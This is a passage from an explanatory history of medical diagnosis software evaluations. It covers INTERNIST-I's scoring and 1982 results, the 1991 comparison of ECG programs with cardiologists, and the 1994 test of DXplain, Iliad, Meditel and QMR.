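A higher score for one disease than another is meaningful only if the two are competing explanations of the same findings. A patient with liver disease may also have arthritis, for example, and a high score for one is not evidence against the other. INTERNIST-I therefore needed a way to decide which diseases were competing.

The group first tried a fixed classification that put each disease under one heading, such as liver infections. But infectious mononucleosis is an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes, so it belonged under two headings. The group replaced the headings with a rule that the program applied separately to each patient.

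Two diseases compete if one explains every finding that the other explains, so assuming the patient has both explains nothing more.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and swollen joints. Hepatitis and cirrhosis each explain the first two findings but not the swollen joints, so they compete as diagnoses. Rheumatoid arthritis explains only the swollen joints. Arthritis and hepatitis together explain more than either does alone, so the program treats them as diseases the patient could have at the same time.

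### The 90-point lead

INTERNIST-I made a definite diagnosis when the highest-scoring disease had no competitors or led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, as alcoholic hepatitis does in the example. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it was slightly more than the 80 points for a pathognomonic finding. One such finding could still decide a close case, because a competitor that could not explain it would also lose points for the finding's import.

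If the lead was too small, the program asked the user for more findings. What it asked about depended on how close the competitors were:

- With a lead of 46 to 89 points, it asked about findings that would strongly support the leading disease.
- With two to four diseases within 45 points of the lead, it asked about findings that would separate them.
- With five or more that close, it asked about findings that were common in those diseases, since a "no" would push some of them down the list.

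The program asked about the patient's history and physical signs before it asked for expensive or risky tests. If it ran out of useful questions, it could print the competing diseases in order of score without choosing one.

After making a definite diagnosis, the program set aside every finding the disease could explain and started again with the rest. It gave a bonus to diseases linked to the one it had just diagnosed, worth 20 points for each step of the link's frequency. For example, alcoholic hepatitis can cause hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain due to liver disease. That link has a frequency of 2, so encephalopathy would gain 40 points. The program stopped when no unexplained finding had an import above 2. It could not withdraw an earlier diagnosis if later findings contradicted it.

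Pople describes an experiment by Sherman that compared this use of a lead with another program's rule, which accepted any disease whose score passed a fixed threshold. Sherman applied both methods to 35 cases of birth defects, using the same knowledge base. The INTERNIST method found the right diagnosis in 34 cases and reached no diagnosis in the other. The threshold method was right in 30 cases and made two wrong diagnoses. The difference could be due to chance, and Sherman had rewritten the INTERNIST method without using INTERNIST-I's code or disease profiles. The result suggests that the INTERNIST decision rule was sound, at least for cases with a single diagnosis from a narrow group of diseases.

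### Why only 19 of 42 cases qualified

The 1982 evaluation used clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as "Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital". The Pittsburgh group had already used many such cases while developing the program, so it took the test cases from 1969, a year it had not used. The group did not change the knowledge base during the evaluation. The program received only the findings that the journal had printed before the pathology result.

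Miller and colleagues looked at the first 42 cases of the year and rejected any with a major diagnosis (one central to the patient's illness) that was missing from the knowledge base. This left 19 cases, or 45%.

They had expected to lose about that many. By their estimate, the knowledge base included 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case had three major diagnoses, the chance that all three were included was

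0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42%

The program could therefore have covered most diseases and still been unable to diagnose most of these patients completely.

The calculation also implies that the selection favored cases with fewer major diagnoses. On the same assumptions, a case with one major diagnosis had a 75% chance of qualifying, while a case with four had only a 32% chance. The 19 cases that qualified had 43 major diagnoses, or about 2.3 each, fewer than the three the calculation assumed. Miller and colleagues report that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others, but this does not rule out a difference in the number of diseases per patient.

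### The results

Miller and colleagues compared the program with the clinicians who had looked after the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and with the discussants, the invited doctors at the conferences. Pathologists had confirmed most of the reference diagnoses, and the rest were conditions that everyone agreed the patient had.

Both the program and the doctors could give a definite diagnosis or a tentative one. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was first on the list. These figures are therefore closer to a top-one rate than to a retrieval rate, though they count diagnoses instead of cases.

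| | INTERNIST-I | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total correct, out of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total wrong diagnoses** | **11** | **13** | **13** |

The program found three fewer diagnoses than the clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The discussants found ten more than the program, which is harder to explain by chance, although 19 patients are a small sample and several diagnoses often came from the same patient.

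The gap between the program and the doctors is smaller when wrong diagnoses are also counted. A doctor who names more diseases will probably find more of the right ones but may also name more that the patient does not have. Of the discussants' 48 diagnoses, 73% were correct, compared with 69% of the program's 36 and 68% of the clinicians' 41. When the program named a disease, it was about as likely to be right as the doctors were. Its main weakness was the number of diseases it missed.

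Counting both missed and wrong diagnoses, the program made 29 errors, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 21. Like the count of correct diagnoses in Leeds, this total weights both kinds of error equally, although one may harm a patient more than the other.

The program and the doctors often had trouble with the same diseases. The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed. The program gave a wrong definite diagnosis five times, and in four of those instances the discussant had also made a wrong diagnosis. The program also made seven correct diagnoses that either the clinicians or the discussant had missed, so it might have helped some of these doctors. The evaluation did not test whether they would have accepted its suggestions.

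### How fair was the comparison?

The discussants are a closer match for the program than the clinicians are, because the discussants, like the program, worked from the written case. The clinicians had seen the patients but had to make decisions while the illness was still developing.

Excluding 23 cases raised the program's score considerably. If it had found 58% of the diagnoses in its knowledge base and none of the others, and the knowledge base included 70 to 75% of all major diagnoses, it would have found about 41 to 44% overall. This estimate is rough because an unfamiliar disease might also have caused the program to miss familiar ones. There is no equivalent figure for the doctors because nobody reported their results on the excluded cases.

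Project members had read the final diagnoses to choose the cases. Someone then had to translate each case into the program's fixed vocabulary, and Miller and colleagues mention no precaution to keep that person from knowing the diagnosis. Knowing it can affect which findings seem worth entering, even for someone trying to be fair.

The program also had the benefit of later medical knowledge. The sample run that Miller and colleagues published dates from May 1981, twelve years after the doctors diagnosed the same patient. This advantage was probably modest, since Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year.

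### Findings credited to the wrong cause

Miller and colleagues looked for the reason behind each of INTERNIST-I's mistakes. The program's greatest failing, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause.

In case 17-1969, the patient had hypokalemia, a low level of potassium in the blood. The program had diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, and the profile of that disease included hypokalemia, so the program counted the low potassium as explained and did not look for its cause. Hypokalemia is in the profile because it can help bring on encephalopathy, but encephalopathy does not account for the low potassium. It must have had another cause, which a doctor would have looked for.

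The mistake came from the structure of the disease profiles, which mixed the effects of a disease with the conditions that make it more likely. Changing the weights could not have corrected this, because evoking strength and frequency do not show whether the disease or the other condition came first.

Some diseases also cause certain findings only through a complication. Pople cites portal hypertension, or high pressure in the veins that lead to the liver. Its profile in INTERNIST-I included vomiting blood, but the disease explains this only if the patient has developed swollen veins in the gullet. The program could attribute the bleeding to portal hypertension without checking for those veins. If the blood really came from an ulcer, the program might never look for the ulcer.

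The program could also count the same evidence twice. When a type of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, builds up in the blood, it usually appears in the urine as well. In the alcoholic hepatitis profile, each finding has an evoking strength of 2, so together they add 20 points, as much as one finding with a strength of 3. Yet the urine test adds little to the blood test. Miller and colleagues warned that this gave an unfair advantage to the most common explanation for a group of findings. The shortcut version of Bayes' theorem has the same problem.

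Profiles also caused trouble when they left out a finding that does occur in the disease, because the program then subtracted points for the finding's import instead of adding points for its evoking strength. For a finding with an import of 3 and a true evoking strength of 2, the disease would lose 10 points instead of gaining 10. Systemic diseases, which affect several organs, had an advantage by contrast, because their long profiles could explain almost anything. Myers recalls that the group had to divide them into parts, so that lupus of the kidney, for example, competed with other kidney diseases.

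### No sense of time, anatomy or severity

INTERNIST-I put all of a patient's findings into a single list, regardless of the order in which they had appeared. Miller illustrates the problem with appendicitis, in which pain often starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had fever and pain on the lower right for a long time before developing pain around the navel. The program would have received the same list for both patients, except that one would have included acute pain and the other chronic pain.

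The group could create separate findings for a few important sequences of events, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before the start of hepatitis B, but doing this for every disease would have required an enormous number of findings. Myers later described time as still an unsolved problem in QMR, the program's successor.

The program also lacked a model of where organs are. In case 23-1969, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. Both the pancreas and the liver can do this, but INTERNIST-I could not tell which organ was responsible. It diagnosed a hepatoma, a tumor of the liver, when the patient had pancreatitis.

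Two more failures came from poor handling of severity. In one, the program did not recognize how low a patient's potassium was. In the other, it misjudged how badly vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, had affected an organ system.

### One problem at a time

INTERNIST-I chose the highest-scoring disease, compared it with its competitors, and ignored the patient's other problems until it had finished. Miller and colleagues called this "tunnel vision". The links between diseases were of limited help because they added points only after the program had made its first diagnosis.

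Pople (1982) published an example run, separate from the 1982 evaluation, as *Internist-I transcript*. The patient had fever, jaundice and poor kidney function, and had been in contact with rabbits or other small mammals. The correct diagnosis was leptospirosis, an infection that people can catch from animals and that can damage several organs. The hospital's doctors had already diagnosed it, and Pople did not consider the case particularly hard.

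The program began by comparing five liver diseases and set aside the animal contact and the kidney results. Leptospirosis ranked first only after the user had answered "no" to several questions, including four about abdominal pain. A report of shaking chills then separated it from its last close competitor, and a positive blood test settled the diagnosis. The program went on to investigate the liver as a new problem and, after more questions, diagnosed leptospirosis there too. It then asked at least twenty questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion.

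Pople thought most experienced doctors would have connected the animal contact with the damaged organs and considered leptospirosis from the start. In Pople's experience, a poor choice of first problem usually wasted time and rarely led to a wrong diagnosis. But because INTERNIST-I could not withdraw a diagnosis, an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

### The verdict and the attempted repair

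Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians but less well than the discussants, and that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They thought it had done remarkably well for such a simple method. They wrote that before doctors could use it on patients, the group would have to improve the program and then compare it with clinicians in a trial on new patients, measuring cost and danger as well as accuracy.

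They proposed adding the steps between a disease and its findings. A profile would link portal hypertension to swollen veins, and the veins to vomiting blood, rather than linking the disease directly to the bleeding. The program would have to confirm the swollen veins before it could treat the bleeding as explained. A step such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism" could also stand for both the blood and the urine result, so that the program would count them only once.

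This would bring back much of the detail that had made the first version unworkable. Pople recognized that a program cannot check its explanations without knowledge of how diseases produce their findings, but that with too much of this knowledge it may miss a single disease that explains all the findings. He designed a successor, CADUCEUS, to search broad categories of disease first and check the detailed causes afterwards.

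The new design needed far more medical knowledge, much of it hard to find because few published studies described how a disease's findings developed over time or varied with its severity. According to Miller, Myers had already spent ten years on the old knowledge base and said the new one would take another hundred. Miller and Myers kept the existing profiles and used them to build QMR.

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, took a similar view of programs that match patients against disease profiles. They wrote that such programs often performed impressively but were unfit to act as consultants. The programs could not allow for the effects of earlier treatment or explain their conclusions to a doctor. The Pittsburgh group had also acknowledged the second weakness. Schwartz and his colleagues saw more immediate value in INTERNIST-I's knowledge base,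 which gave doctors numbers where textbooks called a finding only "frequent" or "uncommon". Wolfram (1994), in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, also considered the knowledge base the project's major result.

INTERNIST-I would have been difficult to use on a ward even if it had been more accurate. Miller recalls that a typical case took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes, including translating the findings into the program's vocabulary. The program ran on a computer at Stanford University, and only people with an account there could use it directly.

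## Nine electrocardiogram programs against eight cardiologists, 1991

The Leeds program and INTERNIST-I needed somebody to examine the patient and enter the findings. A program that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs) gets its findings from electrodes on the patient's skin, so the user's choice of findings cannot affect the result. By 1991 these programs were in wide use, often inside the recording machine, but nobody had compared them systematically. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on the same 1,220 cases.

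### From electrical trace to diagnosis

An ECG shows the heart's electrical activity as a line with a series of waves for each heartbeat. An ECG program measures the height and duration of the waves and uses the measurements to choose a diagnosis. *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation* (Kors, 1992) describes two ways of making that choice. A rule-based program imitates a cardiologist's reasoning with a tree of tests, such as whether a certain wave lasts longer than 20 milliseconds in at least two of three recording positions. A statistical program, like the one in Leeds, calculates the probability of each disease from the records of earlier patients with known diagnoses. Seven of the nine programs were rule-based and two were statistical.

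### The cases and the scoring

The study was part of a European project to set common standards for ECG programs. It had seven main diagnostic groups, including a normal group of 382 people. Patients in three groups had hypertrophy (thickened muscle) in the left ventricle, the right ventricle or both of these main pumping chambers of the heart. Patients in the other three had infarction (damage from a heart attack) in the front (anterior) wall, the lower (inferior) wall or both. Another 31 patients had both infarction and hypertrophy.

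The project had already run two smaller rounds. In a pilot with 250 ECGs, the statistical programs did about as well as the best rule-based ones. In a later round with 500, the best programs were almost as accurate as the best of seven cardiologists.

The reference diagnoses came from evidence other than the ECG, such as ultrasound images of the heart and blood levels of enzymes that damaged heart muscle releases. Three cardiologists checked this evidence for every case. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* (Corabian, 2002) reports that the programs and the eight competing cardiologists received only the ECG and the patient's age and sex. This put the cardiologists at some disadvantage, because in ordinary practice they would also know the patient's symptoms.

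The cardiologists and programs could label a diagnosis definite, probable or possible. Only the most certain diagnosis counted, so the overall accuracy is similar to a top-one rate. Some answers earned partial credit, such as naming hypertrophy of one ventricle when the patient had it in both.

### The typical program was less accurate

The median program classified 69.7% of the cases correctly and the median cardiologist 76.3%, a statistically significant difference. Calling every ECG normal would have been correct in 31% of cases.

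Two other measures, specificity and sensitivity, show where the difference arose. Specificity here is the share of the 382 normal cases that a reader called normal. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the reader correctly identified as having it.

| Measure | Median program | Median cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Sensitivity for left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
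| Sensitivity for right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Sensitivity for anterior infarction | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity for inferior infarction | 58.8% | 71.7% |

In their abstract, Willems and colleagues describe the specificities as the percentage of ECGs "correctly classified", which is easy to mistake for overall accuracy. At a specificity of 91.3%, about 33 of the 382 normal cases would be false alarms, compared with about 15 at 96.0%.

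The median cardiologist did better on both measures, so a difference in caution cannot explain the gap. Such a difference also could not fully explain the gap in Leeds.

Overall accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of patients. Kors, who helped develop MEANS, one of the nine programs, reports that a revised version correctly classified 97.1% of the normal cases, 67.2% of the infarctions and 42.5% of the hypertrophies. Its overall accuracy on these three broad groups was therefore about 71% for the study's mix of patients. If 90% of the patients had been normal, as might happen in routine screening, it would have scored about 93% without finding a larger share of the disease.

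### The best programs came close to the cardiologists

The nine programs varied much more than the eight cardiologists. Specificity ranged from 86.3% to 97.1% for the programs and from 92.7% to 97.6% for the cardiologists. Willems and colleagues concluded that some programs, but not all, performed almost as well as cardiologists.

Corabian gives figures for the program with the best overall performance and for an "average" cardiologist, the one closest to the median. The figures use the three broad groups, so confusing an anterior infarction with an inferior one did not count as an error.

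| Group | Patients | Best program | Average cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 382 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Infarction | 547 | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Hypertrophy | 291 | 67.0% | 59.9% |

The best program correctly classified about 37 more of the patients with heart disease than the average cardiologist did, but it also gave about ten more false alarms. However, this compares the best of nine programs with an average cardiologist, and a hospital that bought one of the other programs could have got much worse results.

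### Pooling the answers

The researchers also pooled the programs' answers and, separately, the cardiologists' answers. They gave a diagnosis three points if it was definite, two if probable and one if possible. They then averaged the points for each diagnosis across each group and rounded the result to get the pooled answer.

Suppose three programs read the ECG of a patient with an anterior infarction:

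- The first reports a definite anterior infarction.
- The second reports probable left ventricular hypertrophy and a possible anterior infarction.
- The third reports a probable inferior infarction and a possible anterior infarction.

Anterior infarction gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points. Its average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, or "probable". The two wrong diagnoses average 0.67 each, which rounds to 1, or "possible". The pooled answer is correct, although two of the three programs put a wrong diagnosis first.

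The pooled answers were more accurate overall than almost every individual program or cardiologist. Pooling nearly eliminated the difference between computers and doctors on the normal cases, where the pooled programs were correct 96.7% of the time and the pooled cardiologists 97.1%. The pooled programs and pooled cardiologists agreed with each other in 87.5% of all cases. By comparison, when each cardiologist read 125 of the ECGs a second time, they repeated their own diagnosis 76.8% to 90.4% of the time.

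Kors explains that if two readers could answer only yes or no, pooling their answers by this rule would give a sensitivity exactly halfway between their individual sensitivities. Pooling does better than that when readers are confident in their correct answers and hesitant about their wrong ones, or when their wrong answers differ. It would help little if all the readers made the same mistake with the same confidence.

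Pooling answers could improve even a single program. MEANS had a second set of rules for the vectorcardiogram, a recording that represents the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions. Kors reconstructed the vectorcardiogram mathematically from the ordinary ECG, applied both sets of rules and pooled the answers. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.6%, although the reconstruction contained no new information about the patient. MEANS detected more hypertrophies and infarctions, but its specificity fell from 97.1% to 94.4%.

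### Why the reference diagnosis could not come from the ECG

Most evaluations before 1990 judged ECG programs by whether they agreed with a cardiologist's reading. By that standard, a program that correctly finds an infarction the cardiologist missed is marked wrong, and no program can appear more accurate than the cardiologist. Cardiologists also disagree with one another, so a program's score would depend on which cardiologist's reading was used.

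The choice made a large difference for MEANS, which Kors found agreed with the pooled cardiologists in 80.3% of cases but with the independent reference diagnoses in only 69.8%. The cardiologists had made some of the same errors as the program. They saw no sign of hypertrophy or infarction in 503 ECGs, although only 382 people belonged to the normal group, so they missed the disease in at least 120 or so patients. Some of these ECGs may have contained no visible trace of the disease, in which case even a better program or cardiologist could not have found it.

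Some ECG diagnoses cannot be checked against independent evidence. An irregular heart rhythm, for example, is itself a pattern in the ECG, so a program's rhythm diagnosis is usually compared with a cardiologist's reading. The 1991 study did not test rhythm diagnoses. It also excluded patients with major faults in the heart's electrical conduction and ECGs of poor technical quality, both of which a program would have to handle in a hospital.

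### Did the study favor statistical programs?

The two statistical programs had a median accuracy of 76.6%, about the same as the cardiologists, while the seven rule-based programs had a median of 69.3%. In an earlier study, *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), a statistical program that used Bayes' theorem was right for 76% of 180 patients, while nine experienced readers averaged 54%. The readers' average rose to only 62% when they saw the program's report. That study counted only diagnoses given with high probability, which penalized readers who expressed doubt.

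The European researchers warned that their study design might have favored the statistical programs. Kors gives two reasons. First, developers had trained these programs on cases with independently confirmed diagnoses, the same kind of reference the study used for scoring. Second, the rule-based programs imitated cardiologists, so they would be expected to agree better with cardiologists than with the independent evidence.

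The second reason is that almost all the patients had only one disease. Statistical programs typically treated diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so they needed a separate category, with enough example ECGs, for each combination of diseases. Rule-based programs could more easily report two diseases at once, but they could rarely benefit from this with these patients. The researchers recommended adding more patients with several diseases, and with different degrees of severity, according to the project's entry on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

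The study's seven main groups were the same seven categories that the statistical programs normally used. Willems had led the development of one of these programs, and Willems's center in Leuven, Belgium, held the reference diagnoses and kept them secret from the other developers. None of this shows that the result was wrong, but two programs are too few to establish that statistics work better than rules.

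### Later comparisons

De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, tested what the 1991 study had left out. They played recordings from hospitals and other acute-care services into seven commercial machines, at least three of which ran later versions of programs from the earlier study. They analyzed 2,123 ECGs for heart rhythm. The researchers accepted an answer as correct when all seven programs agreed, and cardiologists decided the rest.

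The programs missed between 2.7% and 9.9% of cases of atrial fibrillation or flutter, two common rhythm disorders. They missed between 30.5% and 55.9% of the less common abnormal rhythms. Every program also failed to flag more than half of the ECGs that at least two cardiologists on a panel of three wanted a doctor to see promptly because of a possible heart attack. But the panel was an uncertain standard, because one cardiologist flagged about twice as many ECGs as another. The lead author worked for the manufacturer of one of the machines.

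Automatic readings can still be unreliable in routine use. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) found that about 39% of the automatic interpretations of ECGs from 526 patients were wrong.

Newer programs use neural networks, which learn patterns from very large numbers of examples, and these have often outperformed doctors. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) reports that, across several studies, such programs had consistently higher sensitivity and specificity than human readers. They have also outperformed doctors at detecting enlarged or thickened heart chambers, a weakness of both the programs and the cardiologists in 1991. Xi (2026), in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for detecting cardiac enlargement using electrocardiograms*, reports that a neural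 network had a higher average sensitivity than human readers on this task.

In October 2026, Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues compared a smartphone app with three cardiologists who specialize in opening blocked heart arteries (*Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*). The 33 ECGs came from patients whose emergency doctors had been unsure whether an artery was blocked. The reference diagnosis came from angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries.

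The app identified all 13 patients with a blocked or nearly blocked artery, while the three cardiologists identified eight, 11 and eight. Its specificity was 60%, within the cardiologists' range of 50% to 70%, so it did not achieve its higher sensitivity simply by giving more false alarms. It made eight errors, all false alarms, while the cardiologists each made between 11 and 14 errors. It also did significantly better than the cardiologists' majority vote.

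With only 13 blocked arteries, the app's true sensitivity could be as low as 75%. The comparison also favored the app, because doctors had already found these ECGs hard to interpret and the cardiologists had no information about the patients' symptoms. The app's developers had trained it on more than 200,000 ECGs linked to patients' outcomes and angiography results. Like the statistical programs of 1991, it had learned from independent evidence of disease, so it could detect signs that cardiologists had never put into a rule.

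## Four commercial programs on 105 difficult cases, 1994

In the early 1990s, doctors had little evidence of which general diagnosis program was best. Earlier tests were often small; Riches and colleagues list tests of QMR on 20 cases, DXplain on 46 and Iliad on 50. Each test also used different patients, so a higher score could simply mean easier cases. Berner, Webster and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994) by running DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on the same 105 cases.

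### The four programs

The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began developing DXplain in 1984. The program ranks diseases using weights that reflect how closely each finding is associated with each disease. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* describes it as available over a nationwide computer network.

Researchers at the University of Utah and Applied Informatics, a company in Salt Lake City, developed Iliad. The program used Bayes' theorem, and Li, Haug and Warner report in *Automated Transformation of Probabilistic Knowledge for a Medical Diagnostic System* that it covered more than 2,000 diagnoses and 9,000 findings. From a few bedside findings, it might calculate a probability above 95% for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disorder that damages the lungs, and suggest the $40 blood test for it. In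 its teaching mode, which Cundick, Turner and colleagues describe in *ILIAD as a Patient Case Simulator To Teach Medical Problem Solving*, the program simulated a patient for a student to diagnose.

Meditel, a program for general diagnosis, also used Bayes' theorem. Worley (1990), in *Meditel*, presented it in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Waxman and Worley (1990), in *Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*, noted that developers had applied probabilistic programs both to general diagnosis and to narrow problems such as acute abdominal pain. Before 1994, one test had compared Meditel with DXplain on 103 cases.

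QMR succeeded INTERNIST-I and used an extended version of its disease profiles. By 1994 it covered more than 600 diseases, and its vocabulary eventually reached about 5,000 findings. It returned results in seconds or minutes, whereas INTERNIST-I had needed an hour or more. Miller recalls that Fred Masarie, one of QMR's programmers, left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to start a company that would sell it. First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought that company a year or two later.

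Two of the programs were therefore Bayesian and two relied on weights, but the distinction was not sharp. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) called INTERNIST-I's scoring "quasi-probabilistic" and rebuilt QMR's knowledge base as a probabilistic model.

### How the test worked

Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 real patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. The researchers entered each summary into all four programs, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts, as a group, also ranked the reasonable diagnoses for each case.

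The researchers tested every program on the same cases, so none could gain from having easier patients. The input still differed, because the researchers had to use the vocabulary that each developer supplied. Suppose a summary mentions calf pain that starts after a short walk and stops with rest, a typical sign of narrowed leg arteries. A program with a term for leg pain on exertion would receive the whole clue, while a program that only had "leg pain" would lose most of it. Vocabularies also differed in how programs could use their terms. Bouhaddou, Warner and colleagues explain in *The Knowledge Capabilities of the Vocabulary Component of a Medical Expert System* that Iliad's dictionary stored relationships between terms, which the program used in its reasoning. Each program's score therefore depended partly on its vocabulary.

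The study could judge the programs against the experts' list as well as the correct diagnosis. In a difficult case, a good doctor considers several diseases until tests rule them out, and some may be more urgent than the one the patient turns out to have. A program that reminds the doctor of these diseases is useful even when the patient doesn't have them, but scoring only the correct diagnosis would give it no credit for those suggestions.

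The 1994 study tested only one of the things the programs could do. QMR could also criticize a doctor's proposed diagnosis, list the findings that would help confirm it, or display all its information on a disease. The study followed the "Greek Oracle" model that Miller and Masarie had criticized, although it is hard to see how else the researchers could have given four such different programs the same task.

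### Results for all 105 cases

Berner and colleagues found that no program did best on every measure.

| Measure | Result across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval rate | 52% to 71% |
| Average relevance | 19% to 37% |
| Average comprehensiveness | Below 50% |
| Relevant diagnoses missing from the experts' original list | About two per case |

The lowest-scoring program retrieved the correct diagnosis in 55 of the 105 cases, and the highest-scoring program did so in 75. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap of 20 cases, even between the best and worst of four programs. A gap of five or ten cases would be much weaker evidence of a real difference, so the order of the two middle programs is uncertain.

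QMR placed the correct diagnosis among its first five in 35% of cases, and it did about as well (36% to 40%) on patients from a Canadian teaching ward a few years later. Since every program listed the correct diagnosis in at least 52% of the 105 cases, a third or more of the correct diagnoses QMR listed must have ranked below fifth.

### Most suggestions were irrelevant

On average, 63% to 81% of a program's list consisted of diagnoses that a doctor would have to recognize and discard.

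The reported figures are averages over cases, which can make a program look more accurate than it would seem to a doctor using it. Suppose a program lists five diagnoses for one patient, three of them relevant, and 45 for another, five of them relevant. The share of relevant diagnoses is 60% for the first list and 11% for the second, an average of about 36%. But a doctor who reads both lists finds only eight relevant diagnoses out of 50, or 16%.

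Lists grow long when the findings are common to many diseases. Miller gives an example from a QMR function that looks for diseases to fit a handful of findings. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it returned 135 possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves and a sensible suggestion. Further down were acute leukemia and a combination of rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications. Each of these can produce the findings, but no doctor would investigate all 135 possibilities.

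Although the programs produced long lists, each one suggested, on average, fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had originally considered reasonable. Some of the missing diagnoses may not have been in the program's knowledge base.

The most encouraging result is that each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the panel of ten experts had left off its own list but accepted as relevant when it saw them. An ordinary doctor working alone might have gained more from these suggestions than the panel did.

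The panel may have been generous in judging plausible suggestions, though, because it is easier to agree that a disease is possible than to think of it. A disease rated "relevant" was worth considering for that patient, but the patient did not necessarily have it, and looking for it would not necessarily have changed the treatment.

The extra diagnoses also show a weakness in judging the programs against the experts' original lists. If those lists had gaps, a program's failure to match them is partly a difference of opinion. A second panel of ten experts would probably not have matched them either.

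### The 63 cases that every program covered

All four knowledge bases contained the correct diagnosis in 63 of the 105 cases (60%). In each of the other 42 cases, at least one program could not have given the correct diagnosis because its knowledge base did not contain it.

A program that covered only the 63 shared cases could not have scored above 60% on the full set. The best program's 75 correct diagnoses therefore included at least 12 from the other 42 cases, whose diseases were missing from at least one other program. Some of its lead over the weaker programs may have come from covering more diseases, or happening to cover more of those tested, rather than from better reasoning.

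Restricting the test to the 63 shared cases removes this advantage, but it can also raise the scores considerably. The lowest-scoring program found 55 correct diagnoses, or 52% of the full set. Its retrieval rate on the shared cases could have been as high as 87%, if all 55 were among them. The best program could have found anywhere from 33 (52%) to all 63 of the shared diagnoses.

The shared cases may also have been easier because a disease that four separate teams chose to include is likely to be fairly well known, with many published descriptions to build a profile from.

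Later reviews have used the smaller set. Riches and colleagues, for example, list the study in their table with 63 cases for each program, not 105. A retrieval rate from those 63 cases leaves out two fifths of the patients, so it is not directly comparable with the range of 52% to 71% for all 105.

### How the seven scores relate

In the 1996 follow-up, Berner and colleagues scored each program on seven measures for each of the same 105 cases to find out which measures were correlated.

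| Score | What it records for one case |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the correct diagnosis is in the knowledge base |
| Correct, total list | Whether it appears anywhere on the program's list |
| Correct, top ten | Whether it appears among the first ten |
| Relevance | The share of the program's list that the experts thought worth considering |
| Comprehensiveness | The share of the experts' list that the program suggested |
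| Additional diagnoses | Whether the program suggested any that the experts accepted but had not listed |
| Length | The number of diagnoses on the program's list |

Seven scores make 21 pairs, so four programs give 84 correlations. About four of these would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, even if no two scores were related. Correlations that appeared in all four programs are therefore the most believable.

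Both correct-diagnosis scores correlated positively with coverage, comprehensiveness and each other. This is not very surprising, because the scores overlap by definition. For example, a diagnosis in the top ten is also on the total list. The correct diagnosis was presumably among those the experts considered reasonable, so a program that listed it would also score higher on comprehensiveness.

The link between the top-ten and total-list scores was stronger in some programs than in others, as one would expect if they differed in how well they ranked diagnoses. Suppose two programs each list the correct diagnosis in 70 cases, but one has it in the top ten in 65 of those cases and the other in only 35. The first program's two scores will nearly always agree, while the second's will often disagree. A busy doctor would get much more from the first program because it ranks the correct diagnosis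 higher.

The relationship between relevance and list length also varied from program to program. Longer lists will be less relevant if a program fills them out with weak candidates, but relevance could stay fairly steady if the program prints a long list only when many diseases fit the patient. The relationship between relevance and additional diagnoses varied too. An unexpected but useful suggestion might come from a well-chosen list, or it might appear by chance on a very broad one.

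Across patients, a program's success was unrelated to the length of its list. Shortening the lists would still have removed some correct diagnoses, and it could not have added any.

### Why no program won on every measure

A developer who lowers the threshold for including a disease will usually improve retrieval and comprehensiveness but reduce relevance.

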